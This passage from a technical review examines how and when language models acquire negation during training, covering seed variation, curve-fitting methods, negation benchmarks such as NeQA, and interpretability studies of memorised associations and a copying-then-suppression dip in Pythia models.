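The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain them. They also found clusters in language models. They randomised the final attention layer and output layer of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions, with 80 random restarts. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10% exam questions, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around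 that level or higher. The split at 10% was also statistically significant in the loss.

These experiments compare finished models across sizes and training mixtures, so they don't show how quickly any one run changed. The Qwen runs also shared most of their starting weights, and much of the difference between the groups was in answer format. Still, the addition results are a strong reason to plot each run separately, because when some runs acquire a skill and others don't, a rising average can simply mean that more of them have acquired it.

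PolyPythias adds 45 training runs, bringing each of five small model sizes to ten seeds. It is the best public resource for checking how much timing varies between seeds. The broad course of learning was similar in nearly all the runs. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to recover features such as parts of speech and sentence structure. At every size, probe scores began to improve at around step 1,000 and were close to their final level by around step 10,000.

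They also sorted the checkpoints of each run into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the third change of state came at step 61,000 on average, with a spread of only 1,500 steps between seeds. In the 410-million-parameter runs, it came at step 73,000 on average, with a spread of about 21,000 steps, even after they excluded the two runs with loss spikes. These figures show when the state changed but not how abruptly, because sorting checkpoints into separate states creates a boundary even where the change is gradual.

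Individual answers were less stable. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. Two runs with the same overall score can therefore get quite different questions right. Narrow skills may behave more like individual answers than like benchmark averages. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers the same five sizes with ten seeds each. On a single copying problem, the onset varied widely between seeds, and some small models never solved it.

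The number of runs needed depends on this variation. If one run in ten never acquires a skill, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 65% with ten runs and 27% with three. If onsets vary with a standard deviation of 20,000 steps, the average onset can be estimated at 95% confidence to within about 14,000 steps either way with ten runs, but only to within about 50,000 with three. Three seeds may be enough for induction heads, since *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports narrow intervals with that number. Nobody has published comparable figures for negation, so a tester should start with all ten PolyPythias seeds.

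Those seeds cover only small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten training runs at 7 billion parameters, with 21 checkpoints each, but the developers have not released the checkpoints, so public evidence for larger models usually comes from one run.

### Fitting a curve to each run

A tester with enough data can compare three explanations of the same run: the skill arrived in one step, it rose along an S-shaped curve, or it improved steadily throughout. Let t be the training step, T the length of the run, a the starting score and b the final score. The three curves are:

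- **Step:** score = a before step c, and b from step c onwards
- **Sigmoid:** score = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−k(t − c)))
- **Gradual:** score = a + (b − a)·t/T

In the sigmoid, c is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 2·ln(9)/k training steps, or about 4.4/k, and dividing this by T gives the width W. If k is 0.0044, the rise takes about 1,000 steps. A very large k makes the sigmoid almost identical to the step function, and a small k makes it nearly a straight line, so the estimate of k matters more than which curve fits best.

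The sigmoid has more adjustable parts than the other two curves, so it will usually fit the data it was adjusted to at least as well, even if the extra bend follows only noise. A fair comparison needs items that played no part in the fitting. The tester splits the items into two halves, keeping sentences built from the same template together, and fits all three curves to the first half, separately for each run. The other half then decides between them. If r_t of the n held-out answers are right at checkpoint t, and a curve predicts accuracy p_t, the curve's score is

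Σ_t [r_t · ln(p_t) + (n − r_t) · ln(1 − p_t)]

The tester picks the candidate with the highest score. For a continuous measure, such as the effect of "not" on the logit difference, they can compare squared errors instead.

Holding out test items does not catch a curve that follows fluctuations between checkpoints. If a checkpoint is unusually good or bad, scores on both halves of the test will rise or fall together, so the curve will fit both. Holding out some checkpoints as well, and predicting their scores from the rest, guards against this.

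The tester should also report how much better the winning curve did. In *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, a sigmoid described the learning of 152 people better than a straight line, but in one condition it explained 11.8% of the variation on average, compared with 10.4% for the line. A difference that small hardly shows which shape anyone's learning took. When two curves predict the held-out answers about equally well, the tester should report a range of possible widths.

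All three curves may be wrong. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from people practising four cognitive tasks. Several connected curves fitted an individual's progress better than one smooth curve, even after allowing for the added complexity, and performance often dipped briefly where one curve ended and the next began. Language models can also get worse during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but their largest model size. If a plot shows two rises or a lasting fall, the tester should also fit a curve that allows for that shape.

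A bootstrap can give intervals for the onset, c, and the width, 4.4/k. The tester draws a new set of items at random from the old one, allowing repeats, refits the curve, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity form its interval. The tester keeps each item's answers from all checkpoints together, because drawing every answer separately would treat the checkpoints as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

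The bootstrap can't show what happened between checkpoints. If a Pythia run scores 50% up to step 41,000 and 90% from step 42,000, the tester should report an onset between those two steps and a width of at most 1,000 steps (0.7% of the run), not zero. If the checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart, the maximum width would be 6.7% of the run. Closer checkpoints help only if the test has enough items to distinguish an intermediate score from the scores before and after the rise. At a true accuracy of 70%, halfway up this rise, the standard error is 13 percentage points with 12 items and about 3 with 200, so a model at that stage could easily score close to 50% or 90% on the 12-item test.

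With several seeds, the tester should list the onset and width for every run, along with the number of runs that never acquired the skill. To show a typical rise, the tester can align the runs at their onsets before averaging. This can create a false jump if the tester uses the same items to find the onsets and to compute the average. Models that were only guessing, aligned at their first lucky pass, would all score at least 10 out of 12 at that point and less at every earlier checkpoint. The tester can avoid this by using half of the items to find the onset and the other half to plot the average, because lucky guesses on one half don't raise the score on the other.

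## Negation as a skill, and the tests for it

The methods for dating when a skill appears assume that a test measures one skill. This is doubtful for negation, which covers several operations. A model could learn them at different times or never learn some of them. Researchers have also tested these operations in very different ways, so passing one test can be much weaker evidence of skill than passing another.

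### Four kinds of negation

The simplest kind of negation applies "not" to a property, as in "an animal that is not an amphibian". If P(x) means "x is an amphibian", then ¬P(x) means "x is not an amphibian" and is true exactly when P(x) is false. To continue a sentence containing this phrase well, a model has to keep to animals and exclude amphibians.

Negating a statement about quantity takes more work. "All robots can move" is false as soon as one robot can't, so its negation is "Some robots cannot move":

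¬∀x M(x) ≡ ∃x ¬M(x)

"No robots can move" is a tempting but wrong negation of "All robots can move", because it claims too much. If half of the robots can move, both statements are false, but a statement and its negation can't both be false. The 12-item test that Liu and colleagues used includes this example, so a model could do badly on the test and still handle "not an amphibian" correctly.

Lexical negation is part of a word's meaning, as in "unhappy". It is often weaker or stronger than "not". A person can be neither happy nor unhappy. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues point out in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) that "not unattractive" does not imply "attractive". Prefixes are also unreliable ("invaluable" doesn't mean "not valuable"), so a model has to learn some of these words one by one. Zhou and colleagues list further forms of negation that their experiments left out, such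 as "seldom" and "nobody".

Finally, negation changes which conclusions follow from a statement. "A man owns a dog" implies "A man owns an animal". Negating both sentences reverses the implication, so "A man does not own an animal" implies "A man does not own a dog". The second does not imply the first, because a man without a dog may still own a cat.

In formal logic, one operation covers most of this. If ¬ swaps true and false, the rule about robots follows, and so does the reversal, because whenever A implies B, ¬B implies ¬A. A language model must also determine how much of the sentence "not" applies to. For example, "Not the first time that they pulled that off" implies that they did pull it off. Lexical negation also requires vocabulary that no general rule supplies. A model might therefore have a shared core of negation with separate skills around it, and different tests would then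 show negation appearing at different points in training. If there is a shared core, training on one kind of negation should improve performance on the others.

### Tests from 2020 to 2023

Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* and Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, both from 2020, set the pattern for later work. Both used cloze tests, in which a model fills a blank in a sentence such as "A robin is not a ___". They tested BERT-type models, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it, and concluded that these models largely ignored "not". Kassner and Schütze also found that a model tended to repeat a misleading word placed before the question. In 2022, Gubelmann and Handschuh disputed the general conclusion, having found that such models did respond to negation when tested on minimal pairs with more context.

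Passing a negated cloze test proves little because almost any answer except one is correct. A failure is more informative, but only about the model's most probable answer. Adding "not" might cut the probability of "bird" from 90% to 40% and still leave it as the most probable answer.

Laverghetta and Licato (2022), in *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether learning one kind of negation helps a model with another. They took seven kinds from research on how children learn to negate, including inability ("could not"), rejection ("didn't want") and lack of knowledge ("don't know"). They first trained six BERT-type models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 730,000 examples without negation. They then trained each model further on examples of one kind of negation and tested it on all seven.

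The extra training generally helped only with the kind of negation the model had practised. The exception was BabyBERTa, pretrained on just 5 million tokens of simple language, which improved on most of the other kinds too. The generally narrow gains count against a single skill of negation, especially since all seven kinds use "no", "not" or "n't", but they aren't decisive. The researchers sorted the sentences by grammatical pattern, and earlier work had found that some answers in these question collections can be guessed from the negation words, so the models may have learned which answer goes with which pattern. In one item, which pairs "I lowered my voice" with "I didn't want to be overheard", the right answer depends on common sense at least as much as on "not". A model that passes can therefore judge inferences of one grammatical type, but it may not be using the negation to do so.

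Truong and colleagues moved on to models that predict the next token, from GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and to models trained to follow instructions. One of their six benchmarks has 3,360 negated facts, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong completions. The score is the weighted hit rate, an error measure over a model's top k predictions:

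WHR_k = Σ c_i · 1(w_i is on the wrong list) / Σ c_i

Here w_i is the i-th most probable word and c_i is its probability. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083, GPT-3 scored 0.172, and the instruction-trained InstructGPT scored 0.195. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

A good score here shows only that the listed words are improbable, not that the model is sensitive to negation. A small model that barely connects ibuprofen with painkillers will rarely produce "painkiller", whether or not the sentence contains "not". Measuring sensitivity would take minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the negation.

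The other benchmarks cover other kinds of negation, and InstructGPT's results varied widely across them. It did better than GPT-3 at telling antonyms from synonyms (69% against 50%) and on 258 inference items in which "not" applies to only part of a sentence (65% against 47%). It did worse on 200 items like the dog and the animal (47% against 54%), and its score fell to 40% when the prompt added that the question required reasoning about negation. Chance is 50% and the standard error is about 3.5 points, so it was probably making a systematic mistake. Truong and colleagues suggest that it applied the ordinary rule, from dog to animal, without reversing it.

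Passing the dog-and-animal items would be stronger evidence that a model can handle negation than passing any of the earlier tests. A model that has learned that dogs are animals but answers as if "not" were absent gets these items wrong.

### NeQA: 1,718 questions with the answers reversed

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built a larger test on the same principle in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. The test, NeQA, has 1,718 negated questions, each with two options. They adapted 1,218 of the questions from Kassner and Schütze's data and made the other 500 by applying rules to questions from OBQA, a multiple-choice collection. The rules turned "is" into "isn't", "because" into "not because" or "able" into "unable". Negating a question makes its original answer wrong. The answer to "Child wants?" is "love", so when the question is "Child does not want?" and the options are "love" and "marriage",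 the correct answer is "marriage".

Some questions are strange. The options for "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" are "baku" and "kidnapped", and a model that simply picks the more sensible text will wrongly choose "baku". Zhang and colleagues checked whether more or less confusing options changed the trend with model size, and found little effect. Workers who reviewed 50 random questions agreed with every answer.

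The main experiments used only 100 questions, drawn from 944 that larger models answered clearly better than smaller ones in their original, un-negated form. This selection makes the effect of model size easier to see, but also makes the trend steeper than it would be on the full set.

They tested 17 models from four families in three ways. The first prompt contained only the question, after a line of introduction. The second added a hint to choose the wrong answer to the original question if there was a negation. The third gave worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The scores below are percentages correct, from the smallest or earliest model in each family to the largest or latest:

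| Family | Question only | With hint | With worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 54, 54, 36, 33 | 55, 47, 35, 51 | 48, 48, 53, 65 |
| GPT-3 Text Series | 61, 53, 48, 31, 56, 71 | 54, 51, 48, 49, 88, 86 | 34, 45, 47, 89, 98, 98 |
| Cohere | 44, 44, 38, 38 | 40, 39, 44, 43 | 47, 47, 75, 75 |
| Jurassic | 59, 49, 49 | 58, 48, 44 | 49, 53, 51 |

GPT-3 shows all three patterns that Zhang and colleagues describe, depending on the prompt. With only the question, scores fall as model size increases (inverse scaling). With the hint, they fall and then recover (U-shaped scaling), and with worked reasoning they rise (positive scaling). The inverse trend also became U-shaped in the Text Series, whose models had further training on human demonstrations or feedback.

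Some of the paper's scaling labels are less reliable than others. With 100 questions, the standard error near 50% is 5 points. Zhang and colleagues call Jurassic's scores of 49, 53 and 51 positive scaling and Cohere's 40, 39, 44 and 43 U-shaped, but both trends could easily be flat. The recovery in the Text Series is large, but model size may not be the cause, because the last three models are successive versions of "davinci" with different training methods, and OpenAI did not publish their sizes.

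A score far below 50% can show that a model knows the facts but fails to act on the negation. In an additional experiment, the researchers gave worked examples without the reasoning, and Cohere's two largest models scored 8%. They must have almost always chosen the answer that would be right without the negation. A high score when the model sees only the question is good evidence that it has both the knowledge and some way of using "not". A high score with worked reasoning is weaker evidence, because the examples give the model a procedure that works only when there are two options, which is to answer the question without the negation and then "take the other answer".

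### How two rising curves make a U

To explain the U-shaped curve, Zhang and colleagues split NeQA into two tasks and found that performance on both improves with scale. The first is answering the original question. The second is "understanding negation", which they measured by asking models whether a sentence and its negation are the same or different. They describe the curve for the first task as roughly linear and the curve for the second as a sigmoid, flat at first and then rising steeply.

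Let t₁ be accuracy on task 1 and t₂ accuracy on task 2, both starting at 0.5. The researchers convert t₂ into the probability that a model treats the negated question differently from the original:

s = (t₂ − 0.5) / 0.5

If the model does treat it differently, it switches to the other option and is right whenever its original answer was right. If it doesn't, it repeats its original answer and is right only when that answer was wrong. Accuracy on NeQA is therefore

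t = t₁·s + (1 − t₁)(1 − s)

which can also be written as

t = ½ + 2(t₁ − ½)(s − ½)

The second form shows where the U turns upwards through chance. For a model with some knowledge (t₁ above ½), NeQA accuracy is below 50% until s reaches ½, which means until t₂ reaches 75%. Up to that point, knowing more makes the score worse. Here is an example with a steady rise in knowledge and a late, steep rise in negation:

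| Original questions (t₁) | Same or different (t₂) | NeQA (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 70% | 55% | 34% |
| 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

NeQA shows positive scaling in a model family if performance on task 2 starts rising sharply at a size below the family's smallest model, and inverse scaling if that rise hasn't started by the largest.

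The general idea behind the explanation is probably right, but the evidence for a sigmoid is weaker. GPT-3's scores on task 2 were 49, 50, 22 and 53%, which don't form a sigmoid. With a stronger prompt they were 50, 50, 46 and 83%, so the whole rise falls between the models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and those points don't show how steep it is. In the Text Series, task 2 jumped from 51% to 95% between two versions of davinci. But task 1, which is supposed to be linear, also jumped, from 51% to 88% between the third and fourth models.

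Task 2 also tests less than its name suggests. Each question pairs a sentence with its negation, so a model that called every pair of sentences different would get full marks. The researchers swapped the order of the options, which guards against a preference for "A" or "B" but not against one for the word "different". The stronger prompt even opens with the statement that negated sentences are different from the originals.

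With the published scores, the formula gets the direction right but not the numbers. For the fourth Text Series model, it predicts 14% on NeQA with the question only, but the real score was 31%. For the sixth, it predicts 93%, but the real score was 71%. For GPT-3's third model, s comes out as −0.56, which is impossible for a probability. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the split to explain the shape of the trends, and that it can't predict exact scores.

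Most importantly, these curves compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't show how quickly any one model learned negation. They also shift with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compare the sigmoid to grokking, but grokking happens while a single model is being trained.

One side experiment bears more directly on training time. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews followed by a verdict such as "This does suggest it is good", and put "not" in a small share of the verdicts. When 0.01% of the examples were negated, the trend with model size was inverse after one pass through the data and U-shaped after three. With 0.1%, it went from U-shaped to positive, so more negated examples had a similar effect to more passes. They think that training reduces the error on common sentences first and on rare ones, such as negated sentences, only later. That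 would make negation appear late but not necessarily suddenly, and two points in training are too few to tell whether the change is sudden.

### Scores of recent models

The results so far come from models released before 2025 and are weak evidence of how well current models handle negation. The open-answer test by Yoon and colleagues is more recent and contains about 105,000 pairs of plain and negated prompts, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" as the negation. For each question a model answered correctly, they recorded whether it gave a different answer to the negated version, and whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city when the original answer was a city.

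| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
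| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |

Averaged over six sources of questions, the three Gemma models improve with size, whereas GPT-3 got worse with size on NeQA when it was given only the question. On one of the six sources, about the family relations of invented people, the Gemma scores fall from 66% to 50% and then rise to 70% as size increases. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers by hand, and their majority verdict agreed with Luna's in 96% of cases.

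A model passes this test if its answer changes, which doesn't show that it understood the negation. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about what is not a country's capital would pass for every country except France. Yoon and colleagues found that models do have default answers like this. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its default differed from the original answer, but in only 34% when the two were the same.

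Failures are ambiguous too. Hardly anyone asks "What is by no means the capital of India?", and a model might treat the odd wording as a slip and answer the usual question. Models may also do better if they write out their reasoning first, as they did on NeQA. The scores are still good evidence that recent models don't apply "not" reliably in short answers, and they are consistent with a model having only partly acquired the skill.

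### Does a base model try to answer correctly?

All eight of those models had further training to follow instructions. Pretraining checkpoints, which researchers call base models, have not had this training. In *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas object to testing base models for reasoning at all. A base model has learned to continue text plausibly, and plausible text includes mistakes. For example, a textbook may include a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong. If a base model continues a question in that style, a tester who reads only the first token will record a failure of reasoning.

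A model can also get the right answer by accident. One of their examples is "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is "Sam made dinner", but a model could ignore the "not" and still produce it with two copying habits, by choosing the name that has appeared only once and then repeating the words that followed it earlier.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas tested this idea on if-then arguments without negation. They gave 13 base models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) 7,600 prompts with a valid conclusion and 7,600 where copying in the same way leads to an invalid one. Most models usually produced the copied conclusion in both cases. This is strong evidence that a base model can reach a correct conclusion without reasoning.

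Minimal pairs address much of this objection. If the tester changes "Ann did not have lunch" to "Ann had lunch", the copying habits still lead to "Sam made dinner". So if the logit for that conclusion, relative to an alternative, is higher with "not" than without it, those habits can't be the reason. A tendency to continue with a wrong answer or another question largely cancels out too, as does a general bias towards "false". The tester only needs to find when "not" began to change the model's predictions of plausible text in the appropriate direction, without assuming that the model is trying to be right. Zhou and colleagues found that "not" had this effect in over 95% of pairs in finished models, even though those models got only about half of the negated prompts right.

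The reply works for tests of sensitivity to negation but not for tests of accuracy. A base model that prefers "bird" after "A robin is not a" may be reproducing a common phrase, so the tester can't count that as a reasoning error. Finetuning each checkpoint first, as Snell and colleagues did with other skills, would train it to answer the question but could also teach it negation. Minimal pairs also need a control, because adding any word can shift the logits. A tester can insert a neutral word such as "really" where "not" would go and subtract its effect from the effect of "not".

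## How memorised associations distort the learning curve for negation

Zhou and colleagues found that finished base models respond to "not" in nearly every minimal pair but still get about half of the negated prompts wrong. They also tested one model at several points in pretraining, and its accuracy on negated prompts fell before it rose. The model may have been getting better at negation throughout, even though the curve suggests that it lost the skill and then recovered it. This is possible because accuracy depends on whether the effect of "not" outweighs the preference the model would have without it.

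### What 648 pairs of prompts showed

A typical pair of prompts is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", where the answer is "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the answer is "dog". Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand, had GPT-4 generate another 81, and put each of the 162 into four templates, making 648 pairs.

A model gets a prompt right if it gives the correct animal the higher logit. Sensitivity again counts any shift towards "dog", however small, after adding "not". The table gives the results in per cent for six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters. The last column shows negative accuracy after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

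| Model | Positive accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy | Negative accuracy without late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

The gap between sensitivity and negative accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of "dog" over some other animal. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several suitable answers, negative accuracy was between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity was at least 97% in every model.

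### The preference and the shift

The definitions of the three measures explain how a model can be so sensitive and so often wrong. For one pair, let B be the logit of "frog" minus the logit of "dog" on the positive prompt, and let N be the amount by which "not" moves this difference towards "dog". On the negated prompt the difference is then B − N, so

- positive accuracy is the share of pairs with B > 0
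- sensitivity is the share of pairs with N > 0
- negative accuracy is the share of pairs with N > B

"Not" changes the answer only if its effect (N) is larger than the preference for "frog" (B). In Llama 3.1, N was above zero in 97.4% of pairs but above B in only 50.5%. So in at least 46.9% of pairs, "not" shifted the preference in the right direction, but too little to change the answer.

During training, B and N can both grow smoothly while the answer flips twice. Here is an invented example, with t as the training step in thousands:

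B = 2 · (1 − exp(−t/10))

N = 0.1 + 0.03 · t

| Step | B | N | N − B | Answer to the negated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 | right |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.06 | wrong |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 0.40 | −0.86 | wrong |
| 30,000 | 1.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | wrong |
| 60,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 | −0.10 | wrong |
| 70,000 | 2.00 | 2.20 | +0.20 | right |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 3.10 | +1.10 | right |

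The model's answer is right at first, turns wrong after about 600 steps, and turns right again after about 63,000. The effect of "not" grows by 0.03 every 1,000 steps throughout training, and nothing special happens in the network at either point. The answer is right at first only by luck, because the effect of "not" and the memorised association both start close to zero.

On a test with many pairs, negative accuracy would dip before rising. Suppose the average of N − B follows the path in the table and the values for individual pairs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. Negative accuracy then starts at 54%, falls to 15% near step 19,000 and reaches 86% by step 100,000.

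Zhou and colleagues found a curve of roughly this shape in OLMo 2's checkpoints. Negative accuracy dropped steeply early in pretraining, then recovered and levelled off. They plot only the two accuracies, but report that the model was sensitive to negation early on. B probably grew faster than N at first, then N caught up and the two settled at similar sizes.

The dip also helps to interpret the final score of 54%. A model that guessed on negated prompts would score about 50% throughout training, so a fall far below that level indicates a systematic preference for the un-negated answer. The final score could still mean that N and B are nearly equal in most pairs, or that N is much larger than B in about half of them and much smaller in the rest. Publishing N − B for each pair would show which explanation is correct.

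"Frog" is the correct answer to the positive prompt, and B grows partly because the model learns that frogs are amphibians. Accuracy on negated prompts can therefore fall because the model has learned something true. B also grows because "frog" and "amphibian" often occur together in the training text, and this memorised association favours "frog" whatever the sentence says about amphibians. A tester could estimate the association alone with a sentence that mentions amphibians but does not need one as the next word, such as "The amphibian house was closed, so the children went to see the". If the model favours "frog" more there than in the same sentence about the monkey house, the difference comes from the association.

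### When "not" only weakens a preference

High sensitivity is weaker evidence of negation than it looks. If "not" merely made a model less certain and halved every logit difference, N would be B/2, which is above zero whenever B is. For OLMo 2, B is above zero in 96.3% of pairs, so its sensitivity would be 96.3%, close to the measured 97.8%, even though "not" would never reverse a preference.

If "not" merely halved every difference, the fully trained OLMo 2 would be right on only the 3.7% of negated prompts where it already preferred "dog". Its negative accuracy was 54%, so "not" reversed its preference in at least half of the pairs.

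At the early checkpoints, where negative accuracy was far lower, it is much harder to rule out that negation simply weakened the model's preference. Zhou and colleagues checked that sensitivity was not due to chance. For each of the six models, they replaced the two answers with arbitrary tokens, repeated this 500 times, and never got an average shift as large as the real one. But a model has no strong preference between arbitrary tokens that negation could weaken, so a model that only became less certain would pass this check too. The word "indeed" in the positive prompts is a partial control, since both prompts then contain an extra word. However, "indeed" may strengthen the preference for "frog" and so inflate N.

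An N above zero at an early checkpoint is therefore not enough to show when negation began. A tester could compare the effect of "not" with that of a word that adds doubt without reversing the meaning, such as "reportedly". Plotting N against B for every pair at each checkpoint would also help. Weakening can move the preference towards zero but not past it, so pairs in which N exceeds a clearly positive B are the best sign that the model has begun to negate.

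### How the two effects compete inside a finished model

Zhou and colleagues traced the processing of "not" in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. By the fourth of Llama's 32 layers, a simple classifier could use the activity at the word "amphibian" to identify almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated. Early attention heads had evidently carried "not" forward to the word it applies to. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14, then carried the result to the position where the model produces its answer. When they disabled this attention, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.

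The researchers considered two ways in which the middle layers might turn "not" into an answer. In what they call suppression, the model promotes animals in general and suppresses amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes other animals. To compare the two, they translated the output of the attention layers into the words it promoted or suppressed most, and used another language model to identify which of those words were relevant. For "not gas", the output promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia", it promoted "America".

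The judge found promoted words related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of prompts, and suppressed words related to the original concept in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both construction and suppression but rely more on construction. The figures are generous, because one relevant word among the top ten in any of the nine layers they examined was enough to count. The researchers also inspected individual features in the later layers for about 20 prompts and found interpretable features that promoted suitable answers in eight, which points in the same direction but is a small sample.

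Slightly later in the network, attention lowers accuracy on negated prompts. The researchers disabled it by letting the final position attend only to its own token and a start marker that carries no content, so it could no longer draw information from "amphibian" or "not". Doing this from layer 17 onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Accuracy on positive prompts had already nearly reached its normal level by that layer, so the later attention layers did little for those prompts.

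For each model, the researchers report results for the starting layer that scored best on the same prompts, which slightly inflates the method's scores. That can hardly explain gains of about 15 points or more in four of the six models. But about a third of the negated prompts still got the wrong answer, so late attention is only part of the problem. The experiment also doesn't show whether N exceeded B in more pairs because removing late attention made B smaller, N larger, or both.

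Zhou and colleagues suggest that the harmful attention heads formed early in pretraining and caused the dip in OLMo 2. They infer this from the timing of the dip, since they report the ablation only for finished models. Repeating the ablation at the checkpoints where negative accuracy was lowest would test this directly. Other researchers have run similar experiments on a different task with a similar dip.

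### Naming the wrong person

Given the opening "Mary and John met for lunch, and John passed the salt to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model has to choose the name that occurred once, so a tendency to favour repeated names leads to the wrong answer.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested this in Pythia models. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy began near chance, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later became almost perfect. The 410-million and 1-billion models fell to 29.3% and 36.3% at their lowest. Nine more runs of the 160-million model, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below chance, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. The loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so the model was getting better at prediction in general while it got worse at this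 choice. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier abstract on the same dip, reports it in 15 training runs from two model families.

A user of the model would not have noticed the dip, because the test compares two words that the model was unlikely to write. At the low point, the model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its most probable next token was neither. Tests that compare "frog" with "dog" may also be comparing two unlikely words at early checkpoints, so a dip in their scores doesn't necessarily mean that the model has started to write false sentences.

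The models failed even though they contained information about the repetition. In *Detection Without Suppression*, a probe used the activity at the second "John" to detect the repeated name with 99% accuracy, at a time when the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. But a probe on the untrained network already reached about 89%, so most of that accuracy did not depend on training. A probe can also find information that the model does not use. When Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction that encoded repetition, the model's accuracy fell from 31.7% to as low as 23%, so this signal did not cause the model's errors.

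They learned more from patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced its internal activity at the second "John" with activity from a version that had "Alice" in that place. They then measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

| Checkpoint of the 160-million model | Unchanged | After patching | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.20 | +0.95 |
| Step 143,000 | +3.79 | −0.33 | −4.12 |

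The same information about the second "John" harmed the answer early in training and was essential to it later. Patching in random activity of the same strength had almost the same effect as patching in activity from the "Alice" sentence, so the change came from removing information about "John" rather than inserting another name. Patching at three other positions in the sentence also had large effects, but none of those effects changed sign between the two checkpoints.

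Further experiments identified two competing processes. At step 2,000, a group of 21 attention heads was copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing their output with an average from sentences without repetition improved the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed which name these heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, so they really were copying. In the finished model, another head does the opposite. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin followed this suppressing head back through training:

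| Step | Share of attention on the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.3 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.6 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.2 |

Copying came first, and accuracy recovered as suppression developed. To test whether the suppressing head could cause the recovery, the researchers put its weights from the finished model into the model at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, and the change closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the two checkpoints. In the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, it closed 68% and 41% of the gap. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the head had yet to learn suppression and was not just doing it too weakly.

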